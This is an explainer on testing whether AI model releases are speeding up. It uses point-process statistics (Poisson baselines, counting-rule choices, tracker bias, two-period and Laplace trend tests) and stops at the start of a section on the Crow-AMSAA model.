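# Are AI models being released at a rising rate? Testing release dates as a point process

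## What does it mean to treat model releases as a point process?

AI companies announce new models on a known day, so anyone can write the field's recent history as a list of dates. Since 2023, releases have become closer together. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) lists 67 flagship releases, meaning a company's leading text or reasoning models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The average time between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported the same trend for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, from one model every 73 days in 2023 to one every 18 in 2026.

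People watch release dates because AI systems that help build their successors ought to make those successors arrive sooner, and the dates are among the few signs of that work that outsiders can see. The management scholar Ethan Mollick expressed roughly this idea in June 2026, and his remark prompted SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026).

Before looking for a cause of the short gaps between releases, we need to check whether chance could explain them. Random events bunch up and thin out even when their underlying rate is constant, so any long enough list of release dates will contain some run of short gaps. We can work out how much bunching to expect from chance with a small amount of probability theory.

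### Events, counts and rates

A point process is a random sequence of events in time, described by when the events happen. Seismologists use point processes to study earthquakes, and engineers use them to study machine breakdowns. For AI models, this description is deliberately crude. It counts GPT-4 and a modest update to GPT-4 as one event each, and ignores ability, size and price. Analysts must also decide beforehand which launches to count, and this counting rule can change the answer.

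Two other descriptions contain the same information as the list of dates. The first is the counting process N(t), the number of releases up to time t, which starts at zero and rises by one at each release. In Segreto's count, N(t) was 8 at the end of 2023, 20 at the end of 2024, 44 at the end of 2025 and 67 on July 16, 2026. The second is the sequence of inter-arrival times, the gaps between consecutive releases.

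The rate, written λ(t), is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media*, define it through a very short interval of length h:

$$\lambda(t)=\lim_{h\to 0}\frac{P(\text{one event between } t \text{ and } t+h)}{h}$$

At a rate of one release every 8 days, for example, the chance of a release in the next hour is about 1 in 192. The rate is a property of the process that produces the release dates, so we have to use tests to infer it from the dates on record.

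The standard definition of a point process, given in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024), allows only one event at any instant, but release lists record only the date, and labs sometimes release models on the same day. GPT-4 and the first Claude both came out on March 14, 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic again released models on the same day on September 22, 2026. The mismatch probably does little harm. At one release every 8 days, chance alone would put two or more on the same date two or three times a year, and recording the hour of each announcement would separate them.

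### The Poisson process

In a Poisson process, events occur independently of one another: a release today makes a release tomorrow neither more nor less likely. The simplest version has a constant rate λ. The number of events in a window of length t then follows the Poisson distribution, with mean λt:

$$P(k \text{ events})=\frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!}$$

The distribution of the gaps follows from the same two assumptions, constancy and independence. Take the t days after a release and cut them into n equal slivers. Each sliver contains a release with probability of about λt/n, so it stays empty with probability 1 − λt/n. Because the slivers are independent, the chance that all of them stay empty is the product of n such terms, and as the slivers get thinner that product settles on a limit:

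$$P(\text{gap}>t)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\left(1-\frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n=e^{-\lambda t}$$

This is the exponential distribution. Its mean is 1/λ, so a rate of one eighth per day is the same as an average gap of 8 days.

Under a constant rate, the gaps between releases follow an exponential distribution, in which the shortest gaps are the most common. If the gaps average 8 days, about 12% last a day or less, half last less than five and a half days, and 5% last more than 24 days. Segreto's gaps for 2026 have a mean of 8 days and a median of 7, which is slightly more even than an exponential distribution would give. With only 23 releases, though, the median would vary by a day or two around 5.5 by chance, so the difference is little evidence against a constant rate.

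Exponential gaps also have no memory. As Rizoiu and colleagues show in a few lines, the chance of waiting another t days is the same whether the last release was this morning or three weeks ago:

$$P(\text{gap}>m+t \mid \text{gap}>m)=\frac{e^{-\lambda(m+t)}}{e^{-\lambda m}}=e^{-\lambda t}$$

A single lab's releases clearly don't follow a Poisson process, since a company that shipped its flagship yesterday is very unlikely to ship another today. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models each firm as waiting until its unreleased improvements justify the cost of a release, which makes its launches come at regular intervals. Releases pooled across many labs could come closer to a Poisson process. By a classical result in probability, the combined events of many sparse, independent schedules approach a Poisson process as the number of schedules grows, even if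 each schedule is regular. But seven labs are not many, and they are hardly independent, since they watch one another. We therefore use the Poisson process as a baseline for comparison, without assuming that releases follow it.

The rate may also change over time while the events stay independent. The expected number of events between two dates is then the area under λ(t) between them, and the chance that a gap following a release at time T exceeds t becomes

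$$P(\text{gap}>t)=\exp\left(-\int_T^{T+t}\lambda(s)\,ds\right)$$

When λ is constant, the integral is λt, which gives the earlier formula. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives two common ways to model a changing rate. In the power law, the expected count grows as a power of time, and an exponent above one means a rising rate. In the exponential law, the rate grows or shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time. If the industry's gap is "roughly halving annually", as Segreto describes it, the rate follows an exponential law and roughly doubles each year. The handbook's events are failures of a repairable machine, where a rising rate means that the machine is wearing out, but the same formulas apply to model releases.

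If one release makes another more likely for a while, the rate depends on past events and the process is not Poisson. This would happen if rival labs responded to each other's launches with releases of their own.

### Reading a cumulative count

Release dates are usually plotted as N(t), the total number of models released by time t. The total never falls, so the plot is easy to misread as a rising rate. A lab that releases one model a month has 12 after one year, 24 after two and 36 after three, which looks like impressive growth even though its rate is constant.

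Under a constant rate, the expected count is λt, a straight line with slope λ. Acceleration appears only as an upward bend. As SwiftAlerts notes about its own chart, a rising cumulative line shows only that releases are still happening. Segreto's totals do bend upward, and nearly all of the bend comes after the end of 2024. Divided by the days they cover, the totals give about 0.8 releases a month from mid-March to December 2023, 1.0 in 2024, 2.0 in 2025 and 3.5 in 2026 up to the middle of July.

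SwiftAlerts also plotted the rate directly, as the number of releases over the trailing four quarters. On that chart a constant rate is a flat line, which is easier to judge by eye than a bend. But each point averages over a whole year, so a real change shows up late and looks more gradual than it was.

Neither chart alone can show whether the rate is rising, because even a constant rate does not produce a perfectly straight line. A Poisson count with an expected value of n typically differs from n by about √n. At an average of one release every 8 days, the expected number in a year is 46, give or take 7, so 40 releases one year and 52 the next would be consistent with a constant rate. The uncertainty is proportionally larger for smaller counts. It is roughly a third of the count for Segreto's 8 releases in 2023 and a fifth for the 23 releases in 2026. The NIST handbook makes the same point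 about breakdowns, noting that precision depends on the number of events observed, so a long period with few events gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

### What chance alone would produce

To decide whether a bend is more than random variation, statisticians start from a null hypothesis, which assumes that nothing unusual is happening and is precise enough to calculate probabilities from. For release dates, the natural null hypothesis is that releases follow a Poisson process with a constant rate. Statisticians then compute a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a pattern at least as extreme as the one observed. Many fields treat a p-value below 5% as small enough to reject the null hypothesis, though that threshold is only a convention.

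A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a large one does not show that the rate stayed constant. With eight events, a test could easily miss even a doubling of the rate. A small p-value does not show which part of the null hypothesis failed. The hypothesis includes both a constant rate and independent events, so strong clustering at a steady average rate can produce a small p-value in a test meant to detect a trend.

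Releases can look clustered by chance alone. If they arrive at random at a constant average rate of one every 8 days, with no lab reacting to any other, the expected number in a week is 7/8, or 0.875. The Poisson formula then gives the probability of each possible number.

| Releases in a week | Probability | Weeks per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 21.7 |
| One | 36% | 19.0 |
| Two | 16% | 8.3 |
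| Three or more | 6% | 3.1 |

So an ordinary year contains about three weeks with three or more flagship releases, and about 22 weeks with none. Chance alone would produce the crowded weeks, even though they would feel like an acceleration to anyone following the news.

The 6% in the bottom row is the p-value for a week chosen in advance, but people notice a busy week first and then ask how unlikely it was. In *Another tragic cluster but how surprised should we be* (Significance, 2014), the statistician David Spiegelhalter examined a similar case, the loss of three passenger planes within eight days in July 2014. Over the previous ten years, 91 commercial flights with at least 18 passengers had crashed, one every 40 days on average. The expected number in any given eight-day window was therefore 0.2, and the chance of three or more was about 1 in 1,000. But ten years contain 456 such windows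 laid end to end, and the chance that at least one of them contains three crashes is 41%. If the eight days can start at any time in the decade, the chance rises to 59%.

The first week of September 2026 can be analyzed the same way. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese report of a CNBC story. Four of the seven labs on Segreto's list therefore had a release within three days. At one release every 8 days, the probability of four or more in a given week is only 1.2%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 47%. A stricter counting rule might leave out Gemini 3.8 Flash because it belongs to Google's lighter line. The week would then have three releases, making it one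 of the three such weeks the table already predicts.

The calculation shows that a busy week is very weak evidence of a rising rate, but it doesn't prove that the September week was luck. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed part of the recent pace to everyone being back from their summer holidays, a cause that involves neither chance nor faster research. A sustained fall in the average gap between releases, from 38 days to 8 over three years, is a much better candidate for evidence of a rising rate.

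### Has the rate risen, why, and what follows?

Once we have a rule for which model releases to count, we can use their dates alone to test whether the release rate has risen, with a stated chance of error.

Why it has risen is a separate matter, and the dates alone cannot decide it. The release model in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* makes the difficulty concrete. A firm's capability grows at rate g, and the firm ships once the improvement since its last release reaches a threshold Δ\*, so its gap is Δ\*/g. The threshold rises with the fixed cost of a release, which covers evaluation, safety work and setting up the service. With N similar firms on staggered schedules, the gap in the pooled stream is roughly

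$$\text{gap}\approx\frac{\Delta^*}{N g}$$

The gap between releases halves if g doubles and the threshold stays the same, if the number of firms doubles, or if release costs fall enough to halve the threshold. Only the first of these is faster progress, but we can't tell from the release dates alone which of the three happened.

Forecasts of the future release rate differ widely. On September 22, 2026, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, passed on a prediction of a new model every day by early 2027. Segreto's extrapolation reaches that pace around 2029, though Segreto warns against taking it at face value. A higher release rate also doesn't necessarily mean that capability is improving faster. A lab that splits one large upgrade into four small ones quadruples its release rate but ends the year with the same model. The research group Epoch AI guarded against this effect in *Have AI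 capabilities accelerated*, which tested whether progress had sped up. In one version of the analysis, Epoch AI drew straight lines between successive record-setting models and read off a value for every day, because more frequent releases can otherwise make progress look faster even when it isn't.

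## What counts as a release?

Whether releases appear to have sped up can depend on the counting rule. Between 2023 and 2025, the yearly number of releases fell by a fifth under one published rule and grew 23-fold under another.

### The published counts

Segreto counts 67 flagships under a fairly strict rule. It excludes image and video models, as well as embedding models (which turn text into numbers for search), and treats models that one lab launches on the same day as one release.

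Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) uses a much looser definition. It counts every row in a public tracker of ten labs as a release. Keenable's software compiled the report automatically from that tracker. OpenAI has 63 of the 223 rows, and the French company Mistral has 32, more than either Google or Anthropic.

SwiftAlerts counted only flagships and major new versions from five labs, for a total of 44 by June 2026. The chart that 新智元 reported in September covers only OpenAI and Anthropic and shows 42 flagships since the launch of ChatGPT.

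Two more counts have a different purpose. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the number of "notable" models of every kind in Epoch AI's database. *When every LLM was released* is a list, sorted by release date, of the models that the company LLM Gateway resells access to.

| Count | What counts | Whose models | Window | 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 so far |
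|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models, same-day families once | 7 labs | March 14, 2023 to July 16, 2026 | 8, 12, 24, 23 |
| Keenable | Every language model on one tracker | 10 labs | June 2018 to July 31, 2026 | 21, 55, 84, 55 |
| SwiftAlerts | Flagships and major versions | 5 labs | Early 2023 to June 2026 | 44 in all |
| Chart in 新智元 | Flagships | OpenAI and Anthropic | November 2022 to September 22, 2026 | 42 in all |
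| Stanford HAI | Notable models of any kind | Any organization | Snapshot of February 12, 2026 | 119, 98, 95, none yet |
| LLM Gateway | Every model in the catalogue | 55 providers | To October 9, 2026 | 8, 49, 186, 184 |

We can compare the counts using the rate ratio, which is the event rate in a later period divided by the rate in an earlier one. From 2023 to 2025, the ratio is 4.0 for Keenable, 23 for LLM Gateway, 0.8 for Stanford HAI and about 2.4 for Segreto. Segreto's list starts in mid-March 2023, so its 8 releases that year cover less than ten months. Without correcting for that, its ratio would be 3.0.

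Some of the spread comes from the choice of labs, but the counts vary just as much when the labs are the same. For OpenAI and Anthropic together, SwiftAlerts has 24 releases, the September chart 42 and Keenable 90. The time periods differ slightly, but too little to explain the gap, since at most eight of Keenable's 90 releases date from before 2023.

SwiftAlerts' rule is also less strict than it sounds. It excludes "point releases", which normally means versions numbered after a decimal point, yet it gives GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as examples of what it includes. SwiftAlerts counts 13 releases from Anthropic, which had reached only five whole-number versions by June 2026, so most of the 13 must be something other than new whole-number versions. SwiftAlerts presumably meant to exclude only small updates, which requires someone to judge which updates are small.

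### What a name can do

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, Opus 4.7 on April 16, Opus 4.8 on May 28 and Opus 5 on July 24. That is four releases, or one if only whole-number versions count. The whole-number rule is easy to apply, but version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an upgrade. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Opus 5 scored 3.9 points above Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points above GPT-5.1, which had scored slightly below GPT-5. The uncertainty on each score is a few points, so the exact differences mean little, but a rule that counts Opus 5 and drops GPT-5.2 has no obvious basis in what the models can do.

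Labs also skip version numbers. According to 钛媒体's *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* ("release inflation"), OpenAI stopped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety and alignment problems, reworked the model for a month and released it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

A change in how a company names its models can look like a change in how often it releases them. During 2025 Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash several times without changing its number, and Epoch AI lists four dated versions between April 17 and September 25. In 2026 Google gave each update its own number, releasing Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 3.6 on July 21, 3.7 on August 13 and 3.8 on September 2. According to DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), the public log of a commercial model tracker, Google built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 rather than on a new base model. Counting names gives one release for the 2025 series and four for the 2026 series, while counting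 versions gives four for each, with the average gap about a third shorter in 2026. The upgrades were similar in size, at 2.5 points on the ECI from the first to the last of the 2025 versions and 2.7 from 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash.

Model families raise a similar problem. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026 in three sizes: Sol (the flagship), Terra (mid-priced) and Luna (the cheapest). This launch is three events in a list of models but one under Segreto's same-day rule. The rule counts a family once only if the lab launches all its models on the same day. When OpenAI introduced these names, Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Previews GPT-5.6 Sol And New Model Family* reported that the sizes "can evolve on their own cadence". In the next generation, GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, so the rule counts GPT-6 twice.

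Anthropic also began staggering its launches. It released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day in May 2025, but spread Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 over sixteen days in September and October 2026. Google released four members of the Gemini 4 family in about two months. If models launched on the same day count as one release, a lab that staggers its launches gets a higher count without making more models.

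Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, by contrast, are a single model sold under two names, with two levels of safeguards. DemandSphere lists both, while Epoch AI's table has only Fable 5.

Some launches have several possible dates. OpenAI gave selected partners access to GPT-5.6 on June 26 (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), almost two weeks before the public got it. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it after a US export-control order on June 12 and brought it back on July 1. The Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 but published its weights, the files needed to run it independently, on August 28. Meituan, another Chinese company, offered LongCat-2.0 as "Owl Alpha" for about two months before revealing whose model it was. Counting both a preview and the later public launch counts the same model twice. Consistently using one of them avoids this, but the choice can still change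 the month in which a release falls.

Effort settings are harder to classify. Many current models let users choose how much computation to spend on an answer, and a lab can sell the top setting as an option or give it its own name. Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) describes an "ultra" option for GPT-5.6 that runs several models in parallel, and no list here counts it as a release. GPT-5.5 Pro, which DemandSphere describes as a higher-accuracy variant of GPT-5.5, has its own row in both DemandSphere's tracker and Epoch AI's table. The two products are much alike for the user, since both use more computation to give a better answer.

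### One table, several answers

Trackers could differ because of mistakes or missing data as well as their rules. To isolate the effect of the rule, we can apply several rules to one list. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores is suitable because it gives a date for each model from 2023 to August 13, 2026, and a developer for most of them. Where the developer is blank, we can identify Google's models by names such as PaLM 2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

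The table lists 12 models released in July 2026. Grok 4.5 came out on July 8, and the three GPT-5.6 models and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small on July 15, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the next day. Google released two Flash models on July 21, Anthropic released Opus 5 on July 24, and DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Flash on July 31. If models launched by the same lab on the same day count as one release, July has 8 releases. If only benchmark records count, meaning models that score strictly higher than every earlier model, it has none. The best of the 12, Opus 5, scored 161.6, just under the 162.5 of Fable 5, which came out in June.

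July 2026 therefore had 12, 8 or 0 releases, depending on the definition. Smaller decisions also change the total. Dating GPT-5.6 by its preview moves it to June, which lowers the 12 to 9 and the 8 to 7. DemandSphere treated the DeepSeek model as an update to an April version, and under that rule it would not count either.

If one rule gave higher totals than another by the same factor every year, the rate ratio would be the same under both. But over full years, the factor varies widely.

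| Rule applied to Epoch AI's table | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model listed | 50 | 62 | 60 | 58 |
| Launch days of Segreto's seven labs | 11 | 26 | 41 | 33 |

In the same table, the rate ratio from 2023 to 2025 is 1.2 in the top row and 3.7 in the bottom row. Most of the difference comes from 2023, when 28 of the 50 models came from outside the seven labs, compared with 10 of the 60 in 2025. Many of those 28 were small open models, such as StableLM and Dolly, that would not be considered frontier models today. Much of the rest of the difference comes from model families. Meta released LLaMA and Llama 2 in four sizes each, which makes eight models but only two launch days.

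The bottom row also bears on Segreto's figures. In 2025 Segreto counted 24 flagships, while Epoch AI's table has 41 launch days for the same labs. In 2026, up to July 16, Segreto counted 23 and the table has 26. The counts are closer in 2026, as we would expect if labs had begun to give new numbers to updates they used to mark with a date, since a new number makes an update look like a flagship. If so, part of Segreto's sharp rise in 2026 comes from naming. This is only a hint, because the two lists need not contain the same models.

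### Missing models and wrong dates

A list can also cover some years better than others. Someone who starts a tracker in 2026 adds each minor model as it appears, but fills in 2023 from memory, other lists or whatever is still on sale. Older minor models go missing, which makes recent years look busier by comparison.

The size of this recording bias is easy to work out. Suppose that releases occur at rate λ(t) and that the tracker catches each one with probability q(t). The recorded events then have the rate

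$$\lambda_{\text{recorded}}(t)=q(t)\,\lambda(t)$$

If the true release rate, λ, stays constant but the share of releases the tracker records, q, rises from a quarter in 2023 to all of them in 2025, the recorded rate quadruples. If releases follow a Poisson process and the tracker misses them independently of one another, the recorded releases also follow a Poisson process. A rise in q then can't be distinguished from a rise in λ using the recorded dates alone, only by comparing them with another list.

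LLM Gateway's catalogue is probably an extreme case. It lists 8 models for 2023 and 186 for 2025, while Epoch AI's table has 50 and 60 for those years. A company that resells access to models has little reason to list ones customers can no longer use. The catalogue also includes image and video models, which inflate its counts for the later years. Segreto checked release dates against the catalogue but did not take the flagship count from it, so that count does not necessarily share the bias.

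DemandSphere's log shows the same thing happening step by step. The tracker opened on April 9, 2026 with 40 models. The next day DemandSphere removed GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as "legacy" models, and by October 8 the tracker had 121. The rule for inclusion also changed. In August DemandSphere left out GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted security version, as a specialized variant. In September it decided that restricted versions deserve their own entries and added Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, but it did not add the earlier model. These changes don't affect a buyer comparing current models, but they mean that a chart of entries per month can't be used as evidence about the release rate.

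The Stanford figures have the opposite problem. Epoch AI keeps adding older models to the database behind them, so the latest year is always the least complete. Stanford HAI reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024, which seems to contradict every other count. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which used the database as it stood in March 2025, gave totals of 105 for 2023 and 61 for 2024, a fall of 42%. Eleven months later the totals had grown to 119 and 98, a fall of 18%. If the total for 2025 grows as much as the total for 2024 did, it will pass 150.

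A fairer comparison uses the counts from a few weeks after each year ended, when the database had 61 notable models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, a rise of more than half. On that comparison the apparent decline disappears, but some of the rise may reflect faster data entry at Epoch AI, so it isn't good evidence of acceleration.

The definition of "notable" also makes it harder for recent models to qualify. Under Epoch AI's criteria, a model can qualify with more than 5,000 citations, which take years to collect. It can also qualify with a training cost above $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater, and that threshold rises as the largest training runs get more expensive. New models can qualify immediately in other ways, such as with a state-of-the-art result or a million monthly users, but Epoch AI says it may take months to add less prominent models.

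Wrong dates are common too. The site changelogs-info dates GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models to December 1, 2025, although Epoch AI dates the first two to December 11 and 17. Presumably someone knew only the month and entered its first day. LLM Tracker dates Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 to July 9, 2025, seven weeks too late. Evertune's *AI Model Release Dashboard* dates at least four models one day earlier than Epoch AI does, which looks like a time-zone error.

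Epoch AI's table has this problem too. It dates the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo to January 25, 2024, which moves it into the next year. It also puts the two Llama 4 models on consecutive days, so a rule that merges same-day releases counts one launch twice.

How much a date error matters depends on how the dates are used. Moving every release by one day doesn't change the gaps between releases, and an error of seven weeks rarely changes a yearly total. But wrongly dating four models to December 1 creates a false cluster, which would distort a test of whether labs respond to each other's launches.

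Some entries aren't releases. DemandSphere found two price directories with pages for "GPT-5.6 Terra Pro", listing a price and a date of July 9, although OpenAI has no such model. In August, the newest of the 123 entries in Evertune's *AI Model Release Tracker* (2026) was a pair of buttons for saving and simplifying Google's AI search summaries.

### Did Meta release a frontier model?

Epoch AI lists two Meta releases in 2026, Muse Spark on April 8 and Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9. DemandSphere also lists Muse Spark, as the debut of Meta's Superintelligence Labs. But Segreto and SwiftAlerts both say that Meta released no frontier model after Llama 4 in April 2025. SwiftAlerts wrote this in June 2026, and Segreto put the gap at "fifteen months and counting" in July.

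If "frontier" is defined by distance from the leading model, any cutoff strict enough to exclude Muse Spark also excludes Llama 4, which both analyses count, and DeepSeek V4, which SwiftAlerts counts. Muse Spark scored 152.6 on the ECI, 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader at the time. The better of the two Llama 4 models scored 133.0, almost 12 points behind the leader when it came out, Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6). The Pro version of DeepSeek V4 came out two weeks after Muse Spark and scored 3 points lower.

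Access might be a better reason to exclude Muse Spark, since DemandSphere's tracker had no published price for it in August and SwiftAlerts requires models to be publicly available. But neither analysis mentions the model. SwiftAlerts describes its Meta entries as "Llama 1 through 4", so the most likely explanation is that both authors were following the Llama name and missed the new one.

Adding the two Muse Spark models would raise Segreto's total for 2026 from 23 to 25, a small change for the industry as a whole but a large one for Meta. SwiftAlerts describes Meta as "in decline", with a rate of zero over the previous four quarters, and a single extra release would raise that rate to one a year. Counts for single labs are so small that one missed model can change the apparent trend.

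### A rule fixed before counting

No rule is correct in itself, but some are easier to abuse than others. Anyone who has already seen the dates can find a reason to include Muse Spark or leave out GPT-5.4 Mini, and a few dozen such choices can create a trend. The remedy is to write the rule down first, save a dated copy of the list and apply the same rule to every year. A reasonable main rule for language models would be:

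- Choose the labs in advance and keep the same ones throughout.
- Date a release to the first day on which the public or any paying customer can use the model. Ignore invitation-only previews and returns after a withdrawal.
- Count a new version whether the lab gives it a new number or only a new date.
- Count everything that one lab releases within a week as one release.

The third line deals with Google's change of naming style, and the fourth with the false gap between the Llama 4 models. The rule still counts a family more than once if the lab releases its models over several weeks. A longer merging window would fix that, but it would also start merging real successors, since Google's 3.7 and 3.8 Flash came out only 20 days apart.

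The rule gives 11 releases in 2023, 25 in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to August 13 when applied to Segreto's seven labs in Epoch AI's table. These counts use the table's dates unchanged.

At least two other counts should accompany the main one. A broad count could include every separately listed model from any lab, which gives the 50, 62, 60 and 58 above. A narrow count could use a standard that doesn't depend on names, such as whether a model set a benchmark record or met Epoch AI's definition of a frontier model, which is one of the ten with the most training compute when it came out. Outsiders often have to estimate training compute, however.

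To study whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI similarly ran its analysis once on record-setting models and once on "named releases", meaning the main numbered models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, excluding minor variants. It also used two daily versions of the record data. The main conclusions held in all four datasets, so they did not depend on which models Epoch AI chose to count.

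Release counts pass a weaker version of this check. The rate ratio for the change since 2023 depends so heavily on the counting rule that no single figure deserves much trust. The change from 2025 to 2026 is more consistent, with all four counts rising. If the rest of 2026 continues at the same pace, the rate ratio is 1.1 for Keenable, 1.4 under the main rule, 1.6 for every model in Epoch AI's table and 1.8 for Segreto. Chance could easily explain a 10% increase, but much less easily an 80% one.

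## How do you test whether the rate has risen?

LMMarketCap's *Model Release Velocity*, a public tracker, labels companies "Accelerating" or "Decelerating" by comparing their release rate over the last 90 days with their overall rate. In early November 2026 it labelled xAI "Decelerating" because xAI had released four models in 90 days, compared with about five expected from its overall rate of 1.7 a month. Even if that rate were constant, 42% of 90-day periods would contain four or fewer releases. The tracker also labelled MiniMax "Accelerating" on the basis of a single release.

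A statistical test gives a probability in place of such labels. The tests below all have the same null hypothesis, a Poisson process with a constant rate, but they differ in the kind of rise they detect best. The worked results use Segreto's pooled counts of 8 releases in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 up to mid-July, so they depend on Segreto's counting rule.

### Comparing two periods

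Suppose x₁ releases occur in a first period of t₁ days and x₂ in a second period of t₂ days. If the rate λ is the same in both, we expect λt₁ and λt₂ releases. We don't know λ, but it drops out of the calculation once we take the total, n = x₁ + x₂, as given. Each of the n releases then falls in the second period with a probability equal to that period's share of the time:

$$p=\frac{t_2}{t_1+t_2}$$

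The later count therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The p-value for a rise is the chance of x₂ or more heads:

$$P(X\ge x_2)=\sum_{k=x_2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

*Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) points out that this makes the test work the same way whatever the underlying rate is. The test requires that the events are independent and that nobody chose the boundary between the periods by looking at the counts.

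For 2024 and 2025, n is 36 and p is 365/731, almost exactly a half. If the rate were constant, the chance of 24 or more of the 36 releases falling in 2025 would be 3.2%. For 2025 and the first 197 days of 2026, n is 47 and p is 197/562, or 0.35. At a constant rate, we would expect about 16 of the 47 releases to fall in 2026, and the chance of 23 or more would be 3.5%.

| Periods compared | Releases | Rate ratio | Approximate 95% interval | One-sided p-value |
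|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 8 in 293 days, 12 in 366 | 1.2 | 0.5 to 2.9 | 0.43 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 12 in 366 days, 24 in 365 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 | 0.032 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 24 in 365 days, 23 in 197 | 1.8 | 1.0 to 3.1 | 0.035 |
| 2023–24 and 2025–26 | 20 in 659 days, 47 in 562 | 2.8 | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.00006 |

These p-values are one-sided, so they count only a rise as evidence against a constant rate. A two-sided test, which suits someone who would also have reported a slowdown, doubles them. The two middle rows then have p-values of 6% and 7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The bottom row gives much stronger evidence because it uses all 67 releases. Its later count is about four standard deviations above what a constant rate predicts.

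The results in the middle rows are also fragile. The count for 2026 stops on July 16 because Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 that day, so the last day was certain to include a release. Leaving out that release and its day raises the p-value from 0.035 to 0.049.

For the other counts whose rate rose from 2025 to 2026, the same test gives one-sided p-values of 0.27 for Keenable's tracker, 0.09 for launches by the seven labs in Epoch AI's table under the weekly merging rule, and 0.01 for every model in that table. The smallest p-value is the least trustworthy because labs often launch several models together, so the models in the table are not independent events.

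### How many releases does a test need?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. We can estimate it using the fact that the square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 1/2, whatever the mean. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of about 0.71.

To have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be 2.8 standard deviations. The first 1.96 of these reach the threshold, and another 0.84 ensure that four results in five land beyond it. If we expect m releases in the first period and rm in an equally long second one, we need

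$$\sqrt{rm}-\sqrt{m}\ge 1.98,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m\ge\left(\frac{1.98}{\sqrt{r}-1}\right)^2$$

| True rate ratio | Releases needed in the first period | Releases needed in the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 1,810 |
| 1.25 | 282 | 352 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 117 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 |
| 3 | 7 | 22 |

With 12 releases expected in the first year, the test would detect a true doubling only about 53% of the time, so a comparison of 2024 with 2025 could easily have missed one. Keenable's 10% rise is too small to detect reliably in any language-model count, since that tracker has 84 releases for 2025 and the test needs about 1,650.

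Waiting for more data helps more when the change in rate is large than when it is small. If Segreto's 2026 pace lasted all year, there would be about 43 releases, and comparing 24 with 43 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03.

### Tests that use every date

The two-period test treats a release on January 2 the same as one on December 30. A trend test uses the dates to check whether releases are concentrated towards the end of the window.

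The oldest is the Laplace test. Suppose n releases occurred in a window of length T. Under a constant rate, each of them was equally likely to occur at any moment, so their dates behave like n independent draws from a uniform distribution. One such draw has mean T/2 and variance T²/12, and the average of n draws has standard deviation T/√(12n). The test statistic is the distance between the average release date and the middle of the window, in standard deviations:

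$$U=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum t_i-\frac{T}{2}}{T\sqrt{\frac{1}{12n}}}$$

If the rate is constant, U approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Segreto's window is 1,221 days long, and its midpoint falls in mid-November 2024. If we place each year's releases at the middle of the part of the year the count covers, the average release date is about May 11, 2025, 179 days after the midpoint. The standard deviation is 43 days, so U is about 4.2, with a p-value near 1 in 60,000. The actual release dates within each year could easily move U by 0.3 either way, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

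The main alternative, which reliability engineers call the Crow-AMSAA model, assumes a power law with exponent β. The test statistic is

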